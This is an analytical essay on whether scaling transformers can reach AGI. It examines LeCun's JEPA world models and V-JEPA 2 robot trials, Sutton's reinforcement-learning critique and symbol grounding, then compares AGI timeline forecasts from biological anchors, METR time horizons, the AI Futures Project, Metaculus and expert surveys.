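He wants a system built around a world model, which he described at Brown University (2026) as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action. The system would try out actions in the model and choose those whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. It would plan at several levels. For a trip from an office in New York to Paris, the top level would set the goal of reaching the airport, the next would set the goal of finding a taxi, and a lower one would work out how to get down to the street.

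LeCun's record on language models is mixed. In the 2024 lecture, he listed mathematics, planning and the use of tools such as search engines among their weaknesses, but models have since become very good at mathematics and web search. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, from October 2026, he says that they do well at mathematics and coding because these involve predictable sequences. This fits the evidence better, but he offered it after models had succeeded in a way he didn't expect. His claim about the physical world is still unresolved.

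### Predicting a description instead of a picture

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each observation into a vector, called an embedding, and a predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one and an action. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a compact version of the loss:

loss = average of ‖P(E(oₖ), aₖ) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

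Here oₖ is the observation at step k, aₖ is the action, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The network never has to turn an embedding back into a picture, so the encoder can keep the position of a cup and leave out the flicker of light on it.

Without the last term, training could reduce the loss without improving the predictions. Suppose the encoder represents a ball by its position multiplied by a number c, and the predictor's estimate of the position is off by 0.1 metres. The squared error is 0.01c², so halving c cuts the loss to a quarter, though the estimate is still off by 0.1 metres. If c falls to zero, every picture has the same embedding and the loss is zero, but the network has learned nothing, a failure called collapse. A text predictor can't reduce its loss this way because training doesn't change its targets.

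The term R(E) penalises embeddings that bunch together, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another remedy is to take the targets from a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's. LeCun said in his lecture about this family of methods that "we don't completely understand why it works". *LeWorldModel* (2026), which he co-wrote, calls existing JEPA methods "highly prone to collapse" and proposes a simpler loss with two terms.

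### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the approach at Meta, where LeCun then worked. They trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video:

1. A program cuts a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, and hides some of them.
2. The encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. The predictor receives these vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimates the hidden blocks' vectors.
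4. The averaged copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the target vectors. The loss is the average absolute difference.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It learned to predict the next frame's vectors from the current frame and the movement of the robot's hand.

An operator shows the system a picture of the goal. A program samples 800 possible movements and predicts the result of each. It then samples again around the movements whose results come closest to the goal, for ten rounds in all. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture and the process starts again. Choosing each movement takes 8,000 predictions and 16 seconds of computing.

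Assran and colleagues tried this on arms in two labs that don't appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that they had trained further on recordings from the same collection. Each figure covers 20 trials:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
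| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 needed a good deal of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it pictures of two intermediate stages, so people did the higher-level planning. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

Comparing V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, tests LeCun's claim about wasted detail more directly. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement, even with a tenth as many samples as V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. In the same lab, V-JEPA 2 completed the task in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. However, Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a better setup might narrow the gap.

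These results show that planning with embeddings can work, but not that it is necessary. Octo was a weak baseline by 2026 standards, and GPT-6 Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts without goal pictures.

V-JEPA 2's encoder and both of its predictors are also transformers, and the system improved with scale. Increasing the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters raised its average score on six recognition tests by 1.5 points, and using 11 times as many videos added 1 point. LeCun's dispute with supporters of scaling is therefore largely about what a network should learn to predict, and whether it should compare the predicted results of possible actions before choosing one.

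The two approaches already overlap. Zhang and colleagues improved language models by training them to predict an encoder's vectors for page images. Assran and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model, and the combined model answered questions about video very well for its size. If AGI turns out to need JEPA training, the strict claim that no new paradigm is necessary would probably be wrong, but the architecture would still be a transformer.

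### Results since LeCun left Meta

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the company has $1.03 billion to spend on his approach, JEPA. Anthropic spends about that much on computing every ten days, so nobody has yet tried JEPA at the scale of a leading language model. LeCun says AMI's models can spot physically impossible events in video, but the company doesn't seem to have published robot trials of its own.

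He and his collaborators have mostly worked on planning further ahead, which V-JEPA 2 did badly. This is hard because errors build up with each predicted step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. *H-JEPA* (2026) uses several levels, each with its own kind of embedding and each predicting further ahead than the one below. The predictions of one level become goals for the level below, as in the Paris example (*Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo*, 2026). This worked better than planning at a single level and took much less computation.

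Also in October, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reported training prediction and action together. Success on long tasks rose from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs to 46.2%, and on tasks with a lot of physical contact from 28.6% to 89.7%. On tasks learned by imitation, however, LeWAM was only "competitive with established methods".

Good predictions don't guarantee good plans. In *LeMario* (2026), the developer Bai rebuilt LeWorldModel and trained it on Super Mario Bros. The model predicted the next five steps well and could move Mario to nearby goals, but when the goal was distant, it couldn't reliably get him over the first major obstacle. Planning at several levels adds another problem, because a bad goal set at a high level misdirects the levels below (*WARP-JEPA*, 2026).

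JEPAs can also suffer from the averaging that LeCun criticises in pixel prediction. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* describes a correction proposed by LeCun and others. If a boat that steers left ends up two metres further downstream than predicted, the system assumes a hidden current and adds two metres to its prediction for steering right. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), ordinary software also can't interpret the vectors that JEPAs predict. This could make it hard to write the safety limits that LeCun wants to build into the planner.

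A direct test of his view would be to train two networks of the same size on the same video, one to predict pixels or tokens and the other to predict embeddings. If the first network planned as well as the second on unfamiliar physical tasks, using the same amount of compute, that would be strong evidence against his view.

### How much data does a child see?

LeCun also argues that text holds too little data to teach a system how the world works. In 2024 he estimated that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years and receives 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, or about 1,150 terabytes in total. He compared this with the 20 terabytes of text used to train a large language model and concluded that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data.

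His 2026 version puts both at about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 TB, which implies a visual rate of roughly 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB = 115 TB

A training set of 20 trillion tokens, at 3 bytes each, takes up 60 TB. The child now receives about twice as much data as the model, down from 50 times as much, mostly because LeCun now assumes a tenth of the visual data rate he used before. Other estimates of that rate, from 1 to 10 megabits a second, would give the child 7 to 72 TB, so the child may not receive more data than the model.

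Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because what a child sees is as repetitive as video. LeCun replies that this kind of learning needs redundancy (reproduced in Le, 2025, *Model Distillation*). He is right that a network can't learn to predict a stream that has no patterns. But this only explains why a network can learn from video, and doesn't make each byte of video as informative as a byte of text.

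People blind from birth are harder to reconcile with the argument. They receive none of the 115 TB, yet they learn to speak, reason, find their way around and do skilled work. They don't make up for it with more language, either. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about 60 million words by age five, which is about 80 million tokens, or 1/250,000 of the 20 trillion tokens.

Blind children learn without visual data, so large amounts of it can't be what makes human learning so efficient. They still touch things, move about and notice what happens, so acting on the world may matter more than the volume of data. Evolution may also have given them a head start. Sight does teach some things the other senses don't. In a 2011 study, children who gained their sight through surgery couldn't at first recognise by eye an object they had just felt, but they improved within days.

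### The teenage driver and the ten-year-old

LeCun often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without training, and that no machine can do either. He repeated both examples in October 2026.

LeCun is right that no car has reached level 5, the ability to drive itself everywhere a person could. But Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, though only in areas the company has approved. They needed far more than 20 hours of practice, so they support LeCun's point about efficient learning more than his doubts about what machines can do. They also rely on detailed maps and special sensors, so they aren't a clear success for the scaling argument. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies JEPA to driving.

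The teenager has also had about 17 years to learn how objects move, so it is fairer to compare the teenager with a pretrained model learning a new skill. By that comparison, the gap has narrowed. Astra succeeded in 20 of 25 attempts on real robots after seeing one demonstration of a similar task.

Reliability is a bigger problem. Xiaomi's robot trained on 20,000 hours of recorded handling, which by LeCun's count is about as long as a child is awake in five years. It then succeeded in 75% of its attempts at household jobs in unfamiliar rooms. LeCun's example therefore still counts against current robots, but it counts equally against V-JEPA 2, which had trouble grasping a box. A general-purpose model that could reliably clear tables in unfamiliar homes, after a spoken explanation and without robot training, would be strong evidence against his view.

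### Sutton's case for learning from consequences

Sutton's objection would apply even if a model had unlimited video. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he said that a language model learns what a person did in a given situation and can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He thinks intelligence requires a goal, and that predicting the next token isn't one because it doesn't change the world. Without a goal, he argues, no answer is right or wrong, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against.

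In Sutton's alternative, an agent acts, senses the result, receives a reward and learns from this stream for as long as it runs. He handles delayed rewards with temporal difference learning, in which the agent also learns to predict how well things will turn out. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, takes a piece and raises the estimate to 60%. The increase of 10 percentage points serves as an immediate reward for that move. If the estimates are good, this credits each move more precisely than training that scores only the final result.

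The agent would also learn a world model from everything it senses, so it would get far more information than the reward alone provides. Sutton and LeCun agree that an agent needs such a model, but LeCun would use reinforcement learning only when a plan fails, while Sutton treats it as central.

Patel replied that reinforcement learning can follow pretraining. Imitation teaches the model to make reasonable first attempts, and rewarding the ones that succeed can improve it further. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the method shouldn't extend to other fields. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports his argument, since it improved through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

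Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation but has to learn about the physical world by observing it. Appealing to his "Bitter Lesson", he conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake, but said that in practice it has always turned out badly because researchers become attached to it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had started by learning from them.

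AlphaZero is a poor guide to most work, however. It could play millions of games in a perfect simulation, but nobody can run a company or treat a patient millions of times to learn what works. One of Sutton's own examples also supports Patel. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Sutton, proposes that agents should learn over long periods from measurable results, such as a student's exam marks. One of its main examples of progress is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

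Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. He thinks that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. But AGI has to do the things that people can do and squirrels can't, and people learn much of how to do them through imitation and teaching.

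Sutton's strongest point, which Patel accepts, is that current models don't keep learning after deployment. His view would gain support if an agent that learned only from experience overtook language-based agents at a wide range of work. Evidence against it would be systems that start from human data, keep improving through their own experience and stay ahead as computing power grows. So far, no agent trained only on experience seems to have come close to language-based agents at programming or office work.

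### Does understanding need a body?

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave perhaps the clearest statement of the philosophical argument in his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. The learner can escape this circle only if some symbols are connected to things the learner can pick out with the senses. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that much of common sense is also bodily skill. Knowing what a chair is includes knowing how to sit on one, which a list of facts can't replace.

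The best reply is that Harnad's argument applies to systems that have only text. A model that uses a camera to find a mug and then directs a robot to pick it up has connected the word to the thing. Harnad himself thought sensors could provide this connection. Language also conveys more about the world than the argument suggests. For example, people blind from birth often know which colours look alike, although they have only heard others talk about colours.

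A stronger version of the objection is that words mean something only to a living creature, because it has needs and things can go well or badly for it. That may be true of the felt experience of understanding. But it doesn't identify any task that a machine would fail, so it can't refute the claim that extended transformers will match people at cognitive work.

The argument can be tested if it predicts failure. It would be much weaker if a model with no robot training could plan unfamiliar physical jobs, such as repairing a machine it had never seen, as well as an experienced mechanic who also had to work from photographs. It would gain support if practice with a robot body greatly improved a model's reasoning on text questions. Training on photographs and silent video has not yet done that.

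## How do forecasters turn these arguments into dates?

Tests that could settle these disputes may take years, but companies and governments have to plan now. Forecasters therefore take something they can already measure, such as training compute or the length of tasks that AI can finish, and extend its trend until it reaches a level they associate with AGI. There is usually better evidence for the trend than for the level, which depends on an assumption about what AGI requires.

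### Compute to match a brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a 169-page draft report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra's method treats compute as a key bottleneck, as Epoch AI explains:

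1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.
2. Use a biological comparison to estimate how much compute it would take to train a system that capable.
3. Lower this requirement each year, because algorithms improve.
4. Estimate how much compute a developer could afford each year.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

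The second step is the most uncertain. A person reaches 30 in about a billion seconds, so a brain does roughly 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up. Repeating the evolution of nervous systems would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra put most weight on estimates in between, which assume a network comparable to the brain and use scaling laws to work out how much training it needs. She also gave a 10% probability to all her estimates being far too low.

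Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports Ajeya Cotra's forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that brains and computers use computation so differently that the total for one is a poor guide to the total for the other. Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms, but in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to find the range of plausible dates.

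GPT-4's training took about 20 times the compute of a human upbringing and didn't produce AGI, so the lowest comparison was too low if taken literally. Cotra's assumption about algorithms erred in the other direction, toward later dates. She expected the compute requirement to halve every two to three years, while the standard later estimate for language models is every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of about 5, compared with 512 for halving every eight months. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040.

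### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, compared AI models with one another rather than with the brain. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, counts the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The abstract of his talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), gives rates of half an order of magnitude a year from more compute and another half from better algorithms. Together they multiply effective compute by ten each year.

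Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He argued that another step of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". His forecast also relies on "unhobbling", or removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. Examples include giving a chatbot tools and letting it act on its own. These are similar to the extensions in the scaling argument, so his forecast is close to a dated version of that argument.

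His growth rates were reasonable. Fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold in algorithms multiply to 15-fold, slightly faster than he assumed. The largest known training run in July 2026 was 25 times the size of GPT-4's. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have made it 46 times the size, but companies don't disclose all their runs.

The forecast also depends on each tenfold increase adding about the same amount of ability. The school comparison fails here because no single school year describes the models. GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics problems, yet models grade philosophical arguments worse than people do. Kannegieter (2024) objected within two months, in *AI Timelines and National Security*, that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

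### Extending the trend in task length

METR's time horizon, the human time for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, gives forecasters a more concrete scale. Suppose AGI requires tasks that take a person a month of work, or 167 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026, which leaves

log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4 doublings.

The forecast date depends on the period used to fit the trend. METR's January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, and about 7 months for the whole series since 2019. In April, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

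The starting value matters even more. The second row below assumes that the working week reported for Astra means 40 hours at 50% success. The last two rows use Naam's figures, which are about 4 hours for Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success and 16 minutes for the equivalent on OpenAI's own research tasks.

| Starting value | Doublings to 167 hours | Months, doubling every 89 days | Months, doubling every 4 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
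|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success, spring 2026 | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 40 hours, 50% success, September 2026 | 2.1 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 hours, 80% success, spring 2026 | 5.4 | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| 16 minutes, 80% success, OpenAI's own work, October 2026 | 9.3 | 27 | 37 | 65 |

The same method therefore gives dates from early 2027 to early 2032. The 16 hours in the first row is only a lower bound.

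The last row uses a different kind of task. METR's times come from skilled people who are often new to the particular problem, and an expert in that field may be up to ten times faster. According to Naam, the benchmark trend predicts tasks 33 times longer than those OpenAI's staff could hand over to AI at 80% success, and 41 times longer than the nine-minute tasks Google's staff could hand over. Expertise can explain at most a factor of ten in each gap. The horizon on OpenAI's tasks has also grown more slowly than the benchmark trend, so even the dates in the last row may be too early.

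The ability to complete a month-long software task would not be enough for AGI, because a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, doesn't measure whether it can deal with vague requests, keep learning on the job or physically handle an object such as a plug.

### When AI speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project has become less confident in time horizons. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Nobody knows what time horizon this corresponds to. In April Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from a three-year horizon to a one-year horizon, both at 80% success. If horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will speed up as models improve.

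In August the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a different measure, the speed-up that AI gives programmers at AI companies. If AI makes them twice as fast, the speed-up is 2 and the gain is 1. The simple version of the model assumes that the gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19:

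log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months = 21 months, or May 2028.

The starting value is again a weak point, because the date is September 2027 with the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported but spring 2030 with a speed-up of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound. A third method, which extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, gave a date similar to the other two. This agreement gave Kokotajlo some confidence, but he had chosen the parameters for all three methods, and the group acknowledged that its members might have been biased towards their existing views.

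METR then studied progress inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

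The forecasters responded by moving their forecasts forward and trying several simple extrapolations. Extending the programmers' reported speed-up gave mid-2028 for full automation of AI research. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027. A calculation based on "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Adjusting their main model to match METR's estimate gave February 2027, but the date was later when the model also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

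Of these calculations, only the main model lets automation change the pace of progress. The others extend recent trends, and the one based on research taste reaches its 2027 dates even if automation doesn't accelerate progress any further. But people disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recent acceleration. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. He also says that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report, so outsiders can't check that evidence. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their post might contain errors, though they thought errors were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

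### Dates with their definitions

The other widely cited forecasts give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two questions about general AI. Its dates below are from July 2026.

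| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
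| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, a condition many summaries leave out. The panel's median estimate of the chance of such agreement was 80%. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the date by which they consider AGI more likely than not is after 2050.

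The AI Futures dates are instead conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. They are forecasts of what is technically feasible, so a pause by companies or governments would make the actual dates later.

The main disagreement between these two forecasts, which are more than 20 years apart, is about whether current trends will continue and whether AI will accelerate its own development. Definitions can't explain the gap, because both forecasts cover cognitive work and set the standard near the top of human ability. The institute also finished its survey before Astra came out and before METR's report on Anthropic.

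Other close observers drew more cautious conclusions from METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

### A model car as a test of AGI

Metaculus's two dates are four years apart, and the later question is the only forecast in the table that requires physical skill. For the "first general AI system", a single system must meet four criteria:

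- Pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose it can send text, images and sound.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robot hardware.
- Average at least 90% on MMLU, with no subject below 75%.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, on the first attempt.

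The weaker question requires a system to pass a less demanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, solve school mathematics problems and play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, none of which needs a robot. The stricter Turing test may explain some of the four-year difference, but recent models are much closer to meeting the written criteria than to building the car. Astra failed all 11 of its attempts to insert a plug on real robots, and small errors would add up over the many steps of assembling the car's kit.

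A system has to meet all four Metaculus criteria, so its chance of qualifying by a given year can't be higher than its chance of meeting the hardest one. Someone who sees an 80% chance of a system passing the three written and conversational tests by 2030, but only a 30% chance of it building the model car, can give it at most a 30% chance of meeting all four. AI could therefore take over office work in 2028 and still not count as general on Metaculus until 2032. Building the car wouldn't prove general physical skill, because a robot that can build one model car may be unable to do most manual jobs.

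### What AI researchers expected in 2025

The figure sceptics quote most comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its survey, 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. The 76% may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, and those people may have had stronger views on AGI than the rest.

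The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows it to language models, though the question covered every approach in use. Even so, the phrase may exclude the extensions that the scaling argument relies on. A researcher who thought AGI needed lasting memory and practice with a robot body could answer "unlikely" and still believe that extended transformers would reach AGI.

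Another result suggests that many respondents thought extending transformers would not be enough. AAAI asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic, and 61.8% answered at least half, a view few supporters of scaling would share. The survey shows that the scaling argument was a minority view among these researchers in early 2025. It predates the 2026 results in mathematics, on the ARC games and with robots, so it can't show what the same people think now.

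### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cautious forecasters have mostly underestimated scores on tests with checkable answers. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. Also in 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", but the highest score on Epoch AI's index has since risen to 40 points above GPT-4's. His criticism of deep learning's reliability has held up better, since reliability remains a problem on real work.

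Believers in scaling have more often expected good test scores to lead to useful work sooner than they did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, AI was writing just over 80% of the code at Anthropic.

Kokotajlo's forecasting record is better than most. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he was introducing a scenario he had written with Kokotajlo.

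*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland, another of the writers, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the others did.

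The scenario contains enough numbers for its predictions to be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90%, depending on the measures used. A prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and make acquiring chips a high priority appears to have been wrong. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they did publish the ones they got wrong.

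Whether AI progress is ahead of the scenario still depends on the measure. It was five months ahead in November 2026, judging by METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. But Naam calculates that the scenario was too optimistic, by a factor of more than 100, about the length of tasks that OpenAI's staff could hand to AI with 80% success.
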